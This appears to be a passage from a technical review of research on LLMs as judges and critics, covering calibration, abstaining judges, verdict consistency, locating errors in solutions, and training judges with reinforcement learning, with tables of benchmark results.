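The threshold at which a judge says "correct" is a separate matter again, because a judge can rank answers well and still accept too many. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a study of 14 judges that handle images as well as text, separates these two properties using signal detection theory. In terms of the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), its formulas are:

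discriminability = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

criterion = [z(TNR) − z(TPR)] / 2

Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A judge with both rates at 80% has a discriminability of 1.68 and a criterion of 0. A judge that accepts 95% of correct answers but rejects only 51.5% of wrong ones has the same discriminability, but its criterion is −0.8, so it is lenient. If this judge gives scores or probabilities, a developer can correct the leniency by raising the threshold. The lean towards "correct" that Lin and colleagues found may be partly this kind of leniency.

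### Confidence in one's own answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, maths, code and other tasks. They had each model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. The largest model was reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples in the prompt, but without examples its probabilities stayed close to 50%. The examples improved calibration more than they helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

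Models of every size classified smaller models' answers more accurately, which fits the later finding by Zhou and colleagues that strong models' errors are harder to catch. Keeping only answers with a probability above 50% raised accuracy, and by more for larger models. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the trend did not last, since stronger solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker ones did.

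Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before seeing any answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing stories, where it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. The ability to tell easy questions from hard ones carried over to some new tasks, but calibration often did not.

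A leading model from 2026 was much worse calibrated on open mathematical conjectures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), the model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 conjectures. The estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but the model solved nine. Their AUROC was still 0.71, so they were of some use for choosing which problems to try first, although nine successes are too few to measure AUROC precisely.

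ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Five models did worse than they would have by guessing and stating 25% confidence each time. The researchers also report that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, which was Claude Opus 4.6. But both models had a Brier score of 0.103, so this is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration come apart. The Brier score also rewards accuracy itself, which makes it a poor tool for separating the two.

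*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict the scores a judge will give its open-ended responses, which are not simply right or wrong. The small base model Qwen3-4B-Base saw a few examples and then rated its own responses from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 rated the same responses. The researchers call the agreement between the two sets of ratings "calibration" and compute it as (1 − average error / 9)². Before any training for the task, the model scored 0.50 to 0.70 on three benchmarks, or an average error of roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points.

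They conclude that the ability to evaluate oneself is largely present before training. This may overstate the model's ability, because their baseline is random guessing. If GPT-5.4 gives mostly similar scores, a model could predict them fairly well by always giving a typical score, without evaluating its response. The same problem applies to their finding that GPT-5.4's score was among the model's five most probable scores 77% of the time, against 50% for a random choice of five. Comparing the model with a constant guess would show how well it evaluates individual responses.

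### Confidence in a verdict

LLM judges are usually overconfident. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 judges to state their confidence in each JudgeBench verdict. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, with a calibration error of 39 points. The error was larger when they measured GPT-4o's confidence by how often ten repeated verdicts agreed (47 points) or by the probability it assigned to the verdict (45 points).

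The scoring probably accounts for some of this overconfidence. Mistral Nemo's accuracy was 20%, far below chance for a choice between two responses, which suggests that Tian and colleagues counted contradictory verdicts as errors, as JudgeBench does. A judge that is right 80% of the time in each order of the responses, independently, is right in both orders only 64% of the time, so it would look 16 points overconfident even if it stated 80% confidence.

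Neither asking a judge for its confidence nor reading the probability it assigns to its verdict is clearly better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of answers. Stated probabilities were off by an average of 12 points across five confidence bands, and verdict probabilities by 27. Where verdict probabilities averaged 98%, the favoured answer was better only 61% of the time. However, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that the two methods had almost the same calibration error, about 22 points, for GPT-4 Turbo on a set of chatbot responses. Verdict probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.64 against 0.55.

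### Judges that abstain

Jung and colleagues used confidence to decide when a judge should give no verdict. Their method guarantees a chosen rate of agreement with people on the verdicts that remain. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
2. People label a sample of comparisons, usually 500.
3. Starting from a very high confidence threshold, the method counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the verdicts above the threshold. It then calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, allowing for chance.
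4. The threshold goes down step by step until this upper limit exceeds 10%. The method keeps the last threshold that passed.

Suppose 200 verdicts lie above a threshold, which passes only if the upper limit on the disagreement rate is below 10%. With 12 disagreements (6%), the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements (8%), the limit is about 11%, so it fails even though the observed rate is below 10%. The guarantee depends on this margin between the observed rate and the upper limit. When Jung and colleagues trusted GPT-4's confidence and kept every verdict above 90%, they met the target for summaries in only 42% of runs, compared with 91% using their full method.

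The method leaves some cases without a verdict. For conversations from Chatbot Arena, it gave verdicts on 79.1% of comparisons at a target of 80% agreement with people, and on 63.2% at a target of 85%. For summaries, it gave verdicts on 55.7% at a target of 90%. GPT-4 already agreed with people on 77.8% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons without abstaining, so reaching 80% was a small improvement given that a fifth of the cases got no verdict. The larger benefit was lower cost, because the method asks a cheap judge first and moves to a stronger one only if the cheap judge is unsure. At the 80% target, the cheaper judges, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, gave 88% of the verdicts.

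People also agreed with one another less on the comparisons that the judges skipped (82%, against 90% on the rest), so many of these are probably matters of taste, where a missing verdict does little harm. But a ranking of models based on the remaining comparisons will underrepresent the close ones. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled sample. It held when Jung and colleagues used different models' responses for the sample and the test, but they did not change the type of task in that experiment.

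To get better confidence estimates, they showed the judge examples of several annotators' preferences, one annotator at a time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo on the chatbot responses, this cut the calibration error from 22 points to 9.5. They attribute this to simulating different people's preferences, but examples with random labels also cut the error, to 11.3 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over varied prompts.

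### The probability of the answer itself

A model's probabilities can also serve as a judgment. Researchers can measure the probability the model assigns to a program's text, usually as a log-probability (the logarithm of the probability), instead of asking it whether the program is correct. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with explicit scores on HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems.

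The two methods caught different errors. Explicit judges, especially larger ones, did well on programs that models had written, but they failed to tell correct solutions from copies with one small change that broke them. Log-probability did worse on the model-written programs but was consistently higher for the original than for the altered copy. Fedrushkov and colleagues conclude that explicit judges measure whether a program does what the task asks, and log-probability whether its parts fit together.

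Memorization is another possible explanation. If the model saw the standard solutions in training, any change would make the text less probable, whether or not it broke the program. Changes that don't affect the program's behavior, such as renaming a variable throughout, would test this. If they lowered the probability as much as breaking changes do, log-probability would be measuring familiarity more than correctness.

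Log-probability also seems a poor replacement for explicit verdicts on code in general. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) compared methods by their correlation with human scores. For translating code between programming languages, the best explicit judge reached 0.81, while no method based on the model's probabilities or internal representations exceeded 0.35. For writing code, the best explicit judge reached 0.69, and the best of these other methods reached 0.47. Part of the difference may come from the models used, since many of the strongest don't provide the probabilities these methods need.

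### Contradictory verdicts

A consistent judge prefers the same answer whichever comes first. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested both properties in 13 judges, using 650 questions with six answers each. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, swapping the order changed 7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and 22% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The figures rose to 25% and 57% on a harder test, in which all six answers came from one model. This test is more relevant when a judge must choose among a model's own attempts.

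People were inconsistent on 33% of the harder pairs, a higher rate than Gemini's. But different people judged the two orders, so the human figure measures disagreement between people, whereas each model judged both orders. Part of the models' inconsistency came from shifting standards. Having a model write one rubric per question and use it for every pair reduced order effects by 16%.

Low confidence and inconsistency often go together. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a panel of three judges compared finance questions by difficulty. Swapping the order of the questions changed 28% of the verdicts with the smallest margin and 2% of those with the largest. Other changes unrelated to quality can also alter a verdict. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *CodeJudgeBench* that every judge they tested on code was sensitive to order, variable names and misleading comments.

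*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests judges for contradictions in their verdicts on sets of answers, and for conflicts between their scores and their comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B's scores and comparisons conflicted on 23% of pairs. Some of these conflicts are unavoidable on a five-point scale, because two answers can both deserve a 4 even if one is slightly better.

Most of the contradictions involved ties, such as A equal to B and B equal to C, but A better than C. Wang and colleagues treat these as irrational, but a careful judge that can't detect very small differences would produce them too. Their remedy adds the judge's probability for each result (win, loss or tie) across both orders of the answers and picks the result with the highest total. The table shows the share of five-answer sets with a contradiction and the accuracy of the comparisons, before and after this change.

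| Judge | Contradictions, before | Accuracy, before | Contradictions, after | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 72.1% | 17.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 75.7% | 8.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 78.7% | 6.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% | 80.4% | 4.4% | 81.6% |

Before the change, the more consistent judges were also more accurate. This was partly because the standard method recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers, and counted the tie as an error if one answer was better. After the change, the 8B model was as accurate as the 70B model, so much of the original gap between them came from how the method handled inconsistent verdicts.

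### Do consistency and calibration predict accuracy?

Judges that are more consistent also tend to make fewer errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared 13 judges' inconsistency with their error rates on two benchmarks with known answers, and found rank correlations of about 0.8 on the adversarial part of LLMBar and 0.88 to 0.89 on RewardBench 2. A developer without labelled data could therefore use consistency to rule out bad judges. It is less clear that consistency can identify the best of several good judges, because the 13 ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a wide range raises correlations. High consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score on both consistency tests.

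The more accurate of Tian and colleagues' 14 judges were also better calibrated, with a rank correlation of about −0.92 between accuracy and calibration error. But we can learn little about calibration from this, because the correlation would be perfect even if every judge always stated 90% confidence, since each judge's calibration error would then be 90 minus its accuracy. For 13 of the 14 judges, accuracy and calibration error add up to between 82 and 95, which is what we would expect if good and bad judges stated roughly the same high confidence.

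A better test would measure whether more accurate judges are also better at separating their right verdicts from their wrong ones, but this is largely untested. Jung and colleagues' results allow a comparison of only three judges. With averaged probabilities, GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate on both datasets and had the highest AUROC, but its calibration error on the chatbot responses was larger than that of GPT-3.5 or Mistral 7B.

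## Studies of critique: finding and explaining the error

A judge can correctly call an answer wrong without having found the error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a solution to a problem that asks which angle between 0° and 180° has the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), which leads to the wrong answer, 28°. Besides judging the solution wrong, a critic can locate the error (the third step), explain it (cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ) and repair the solution (the angle is 152°). Researchers have measured these skills separately, and models that do well on one often do poorly on another.

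### Generation, discrimination and critique

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared models' ability to produce an answer (generation), tell whether an answer has a flaw (discrimination) and state a flaw in words (critique). They trained models at five capability levels at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. The researchers also used four tasks whose answers a program could check, such as adding six-digit numbers.

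To put the abilities on one scale, they had a model write two answers to each question and measured the quality of the answer that each ability would select:

- For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer.
- For discrimination, they kept the answer that the model considered less likely to be flawed.
- For critique, the model criticised both answers. A person or a program checked whether each critique was valid, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

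Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct. Choosing perfectly between two independent answers would raise accuracy to 84%. If choosing by discrimination gives 75% and choosing by critique gives 70%, discrimination is 15 points above generation, critique is 10 points above generation, and discrimination is 5 points above critique.

Models were better at discrimination and critique than at generation, except on tasks they could not do at all. On summaries, they were also better at discrimination than at critique, so they could often tell that an answer was flawed without being able to say why. The same was true of 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which true-or-false values must satisfy a list of conditions, even though a critique only had to name one condition that the answer broke. On addition and reading comprehension, they were better at critique than at discrimination. More capable models wrote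 more helpful critiques, but the gap between discrimination and critique on summaries stayed about the same.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words. They also note that, on summaries, a model might instead recognise a careless writer's style and mark the answer down without identifying a particular flaw, but this can't explain the result on 3-SAT. The method also favours critique, because the model can guess at a flaw and have someone check the guess. This may be why critique came out ahead on some tasks, and it suggests that the measured gap on summaries is, if anything, too small.

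The critiques still helped people find flaws. When writers deliberately hid a flaw in a summary, reviewers who saw eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% without them. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed (71% against 73%), so the reviewers weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

### Planted bugs and invented bugs

A critique is hard to score when nobody knows what is wrong with the answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) solved this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by planting errors for CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code, to find. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and recorded what each one was. In one example, a program that should create several separate lists instead uses the same list several times, so changing one changes them all. Contractors then rated whether each critique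 caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems or invented problems.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent 50 minutes on each program. The choice of bugs doesn't seem to have favoured the models, because contractors were asked to plant bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes didn't know the relevant libraries. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

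However, the models also invented more bugs than people did. A critic that lists ten possible problems in a program with one bug may well include the real one, and its verdict that the program is faulty is right, but a developer has to read nine false alarms. CriticGPT manages this trade-off by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of:

predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

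A larger bonus produces longer critiques that catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. People working with CriticGPT wrote reviews about as thorough as those CriticGPT wrote alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent problems.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that a first annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. This comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

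OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. The company's newer code reviewer can search a whole code base and run programs. With GPT-5.1-Codex, the reviewer finds more real bugs and makes fewer spurious comments than with GPT-5. There is still a trade-off between finding more bugs and making fewer spurious comments, but developers can choose the balance by asking for only the most certain problems or for as many as possible.

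### Early tests of locating and correcting errors

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding an error separately from correcting it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2 to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one solution, a word disappears from the list halfway through. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, but the best model, GPT-4, identified the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, only 53% of the time.

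Tyen and colleagues also used the same responses to judge final answers, counting any reported mistake as a verdict that the answer was wrong. The table shows GPT-4's results when it checked each step without written reasoning. The verdict score is an F1 averaged over right and wrong answers, weighted by how common each is. Calling every answer wrong would score 78.

| Task | Mistake located (%) | Verdict score |
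|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 44.3 | 85.1 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 65.3 | 75.7 |
| Logical deduction | 67.7 | 83.4 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 42.7 | 78.7 |
| Matching brackets | 44.3 | 85.7 |

GPT-4's verdicts were therefore little better than always saying "wrong", and its verdict scores were no higher on the tasks where it located mistakes well. One reason is that a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. In logical deduction, 45 of the 300 solutions had the right answer, but only six of the 300 had no mistake. A critic that found every mistake and called the answer wrong each time would therefore have misjudged at least 39 right answers.

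To test correction, they told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was. The model wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. Knowing the location helped, but the title's claim that models "can correct" errors is generous, since most wrong answers stayed wrong. The procedure also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong. On the shuffled-objects task, they calculated that it would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower a starting accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

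In practice, nobody tells the model where its mistake is. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K's school-level maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where the wrong options often look relevant.

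Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%. The rule keeps right answers and gives the model extra attempts at wrong ones, so even random guessing would raise the score.

The losses also depended on the wording of the review prompt. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt said the answer might be incorrect and asked for serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked the model to verify the answer. GPT-4 Turbo's smallest loss was half a percentage point, or one question out of 200. Reviewing their own work may therefore have failed to help the stronger models without harming them.

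### ProcessBench: the first wrong step

Tyen and colleagues' tasks were artificial. ProcessBench tests the same skill on maths problems, many of them from competitions. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, and at least three had to agree. Even experts with doctoral-level training needed reference solutions to do this reliably. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts didn't agree. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a critic that never reports an error scores zero.

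OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores fell as the problems got harder, though o1-mini's fell much less than the others'. All these models are now old, so the differences between kinds of model are more informative about current critics than the scores themselves.

Later work suggests that locating an error can be hard even when the judge has the answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) showed models both the reference solution and a student's incorrect one, and the models still had trouble finding the error. A reference answer greatly improved verdicts in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, but it helps less with locating errors. The student may have used a different method from the reference, so the judge still has to follow the student's reasoning.

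Models can also miss errors because nobody told them to look. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations that contained a false premise. On average, they noticed it only about 52% of the time, but when they did, they usually located the problem and dealt with it reasonably well. Detection was the harder part here, whereas Saunders and colleagues' models often detected flaws in summaries that they couldn't explain. The false premises that models notice are probably also the easiest to explain, so locating and dealing with false premises may look easier than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most false premises but did not have the best overall score, so better detection didn't always come with better explanation.

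### CriticBench and RealCritic: scoring a critique by the repair

*CriticBench* (2024) tests whether models can solve reasoning problems, criticise solutions and correct them. (*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an earlier benchmark of the same name.) The 2024 benchmark scores a critique by its verdict, so a critic that calls a wrong solution wrong gets full credit even if it faults a correct step.

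Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, instead have the critic write a critique and then a corrected solution, and they count the critique as good if the corrected solution has the right answer. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to maths and science questions, about half of them correct. To make the benchmark harder, they took wrong solutions from the strongest model that had failed the question and right ones from the weakest model that had solved it.

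Five models have scores on both RealCritic and ProcessBench. The table compares each model's ProcessBench score with its average score on the five of RealCritic's eight question sets that cover maths.

| Model | Solving | Repairing other models' solutions | Locating the first error (ProcessBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 58.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.5 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
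| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 63.5 | 63.1 | 45.5 |
| o1-mini | 53.6 | 67.7 | 87.9 |

Among the first four models, the better solvers were also better at repair, and each model's scores on the two tasks were close. Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in maths, was the best of the four at both tasks but the worst at locating errors. Its specialised training may have made it worse at following an unfamiliar request, so this doesn't prove that it understood the errors less well, but it does show that a good maths score is not enough reason to choose a model as a critic.

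The close match between solving and repairing also reveals a weakness in RealCritic's method. A critic can produce a correct "repair" by ignoring the solution and solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and checked responses to discourage this, but a critic that reads the solution and then relies on its own answer would be hard to detect. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) reduces the problem by having the model that wrote the original response revise it. The critic then cannot write the repair itself, though it could still give away the answer in its critique.

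o1-mini was the exception. It repaired other models' solutions much better than it solved the problems, and it was the only model whose average score rose after it criticised its own answers (by 3.3 points over all eight sets). Some of this gain may come from poor first attempts. o1-mini initially solved only 20% of the college maths problems, while every other model solved at least 40%, and self-critique brought it up to the others' level. On two sets of science questions, self-critique lowered its score by 23 and 28 points. The other models rarely fixed their own wrong answers and often spoiled right ones, much as Huang and colleagues had found.

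A repair can also remove one flaw and add another. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Balepur and colleagues had three models rewrite test questions using a list of detected flaws. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws. An automatic checker counted the flaws, so some may not be real. RealCritic would not detect new flaws like these because it checks only whether the final answer is right.

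### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Tang and colleagues had people assess the quality of critiques on CriticBench and compared their ratings with the verdicts:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

The critics' verdicts were right 81% of the time, but in this sample a right verdict was no evidence of a good critique. Critiques were good in 68% of the cases where the verdict was right and 78% of the cases where it was wrong.

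Judges scored only on whether their verdict matches the correctness of the final answer lose points for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, even if their critique is good. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on school-level problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest competition problems. Verdict scores therefore become a worse measure of error-finding as problems get harder.

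Models can also find an error and fail to act on it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave 14 models engineering problems in which one changed fact made a solution impossible. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the cases it failed, but in five of those eight it still returned numbers for an impossible situation. On 14 of 30 such problems, Claude Sonnet 5 ran the check that would reveal the flaw and then drew the wrong conclusion. These models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but a judge that wrote a sound critique and then gave the wrong verdict would make the same mistake.

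The errors a judge finds also depend on the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why a request had been denied. If a request fails for two reasons, an explanation that gives only one can be true, but someone who fixes only that problem will be refused again. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly, and their ratings were barely better than chance at identifying explanations that would help (AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62). One of the judges reached an AUROC of 0.96 when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved.

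## Training experiments: does practice at one skill improve the other?

If solving and judging depend on the same skill, training a model to do one should also improve the other. Training experiments test this directly, because differences in size or developer can't explain a change within one model. But training also adds data, often written by a stronger model, and may teach the expected answer format rather than a skill.

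### Learning invented facts

Davidson and colleagues trained models on new facts, without practice at answering questions or judging answers, to see which skill the models would gain first. They invented 150 facts on subjects such as medicine and politics, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and put each fact into ten differently worded sentences. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences alone. After each pass through the sentences, they tested both skills, for example by asking the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was correct.

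All eight models learned to verify facts before they could state them. For a while, they verified facts well above chance but could state almost none. Further training usually closed the gap, though Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end.

The models' ability to verify the invented facts also survived later training better than their ability to state them. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, the ability to state the facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and then levelled off. The plateau was higher in larger models and in models that had been trained longer on the facts.

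A third experiment changed a fact by replacing the answer in all its training sentences. The models switched to stating the new answer, but they accepted both the new and old answers as correct. No training sentence marked the old answer as wrong. A judge could therefore accept an outdated answer that it would no longer give itself.

The models may have learned only which names appeared together in training. Some control questions asked whether Hoibalbali cures a real disease such as malaria, and a model could reject that because the two names had never appeared together. After the change, the disease had appeared with both cures, so a model relying on this would accept both. Recognising familiar pairs is useful to a judge, but it is a weaker skill than telling which of two familiar names is right. A harder test would add training sentences about substances that fail to cure the disease.

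### Recall and recognition in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues could not control what leading models had learned, so they used real facts that get different amounts of coverage: S&P 500 closing values, NBA scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The wrong versions were close to the truth, with index values off by up to 2% and basketball scores by up to ten points.

The models could neither state nor verify the most obscure facts. With more coverage they could verify facts that they often couldn't state, and with the most coverage they could do both. They reached this last stage earliest for the share index and never for the lottery. The table shows averages over the three subjects at low reasoning effort. The last column gives the balanced accuracy expected of a judge that correctly verified every fact it could state and guessed on the rest. If the judge can state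 a fraction p of the facts, this is (1 + p) / 2.

| Model | Facts stated | Correct versions accepted | Wrong versions rejected | Balanced accuracy | Expected with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
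| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |

Every model except GPT 5.4 nano scored within two points of what guessing would produce, so the averages are weak evidence that the models recognised facts they couldn't recall. But if a model misjudged some facts it could recall, it must have recognised some it couldn't recall to reach the same score.

Subtracting the raw scores is misleading, as GPT 5.4 nano's results show. Davidson and colleagues report that the gap between verification and generation widens in smaller models, and nano has the largest gap by their measure, 39 points. Yet nano verified facts less accurately than chance. It also often refused to state a fact but never refused to verify one.

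Better evidence comes from NBA games played around 2013. GPT 5.4 could state only about 50% of the scores, but it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 84%, compared with 75% for a judge that guessed on the scores it couldn't state. The gap seems real for facts with moderate coverage, though it doesn't show up in the averages.

More reasoning did not help the models recall facts. Increasing GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium left the share of facts it could state at 45% and raised its balanced accuracy by only two points. It accepted more correct versions, but also more wrong ones.

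Davidson and colleagues also tested for outdated answers using the Billboard music chart, which changes weekly. The models were more likely to accept a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. But Gemini 3 Flash favoured songs from later weeks, which were not outdated answers, about as much as songs from earlier weeks, so it may just have been unsure of the exact week.

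### Rewarding right verdicts

Early specialised judges were trained to imitate existing verdicts. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that this produced a "task-specific classifier" that was overfitted to its training data and could not serve as a general substitute for GPT-4. Judges with different architectures but the same training data agreed with one another much more than with GPT-4, which suggests they had learned patterns specific to that data set.

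Researchers have since turned to reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict, a program compares the verdict with the known label, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct verdicts. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 for choosing the better response and 0 otherwise. In one variant, the judge earned the reward only if it chose correctly with the two responses shown in both orders. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.

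Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed a more detailed reward for *JudgeLRM*. The judge scores two responses from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points if the scores put the responses in the right order and loses 1.5 if they don't. It can earn up to 1 more point for scores close to the labelled ones, and 0.2 for separating the responses at least as widely as the labels do. A further point depends on the format.

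JudgeLRM compares the two kinds of training on the same data. Measured against human labels, Qwen2.5 7B had an F1 score of 59.8 before training, 68.0 after imitating verdicts and 75.1 after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without judge training, had an F1 score of 72.5 but agreed with the human labels slightly more often (78.7% against 78.3%), so the best Qwen judge roughly matched it.

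This success did not carry over to other tests. When Chen, Li and colleagues ran JudgeLRM on three broader benchmarks, it averaged 64.3%, below GPT-4o (77.7%) and Llama 3.1 70B without specific training as a judge (72.8%). Reinforcement learning alone does not solve the problem that researchers found in 2024.

J1 generalised better, although its training data contained no human verdicts. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 pairs of responses in which the worse response either gave a wrong answer to a maths problem or answered an altered version of a chatbot request. The table shows accuracy in percent. JudgeBench counts contradictory verdicts as errors, and RM-Bench tests whether judges notice subtle errors and ignore style.

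| Judge | Human preferences | Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4 | 54.7 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| 8B trained on R1's reasoning | 59.4 | 58.4 | 69.3 | 30.5 |
| 8B trained to judge (J1) | 60.3 | 59.2 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| 70B trained on R1's reasoning | 66.1 | 71.1 | 80.8 | 46.0 |
| 70B trained to judge (J1) | 66.3 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
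| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 | 88.6 | 68.9 |

The trained 8B judge beat the untrained 70B model on RM-Bench but was well behind it on the other three measures, so judge training did not make up for the difference in size. The trained 70B judge was still behind DeepSeek-R1.

Some of the improvement was in consistency. On JudgeBench, the 8B model's score rose by almost ten points, but its accuracy averaged over both orders of the responses rose only from about 55% to 57%. The model had mostly learned to give the same verdict when the responses were swapped, which makes it a more useful judge but not much better at recognising the correct answer.

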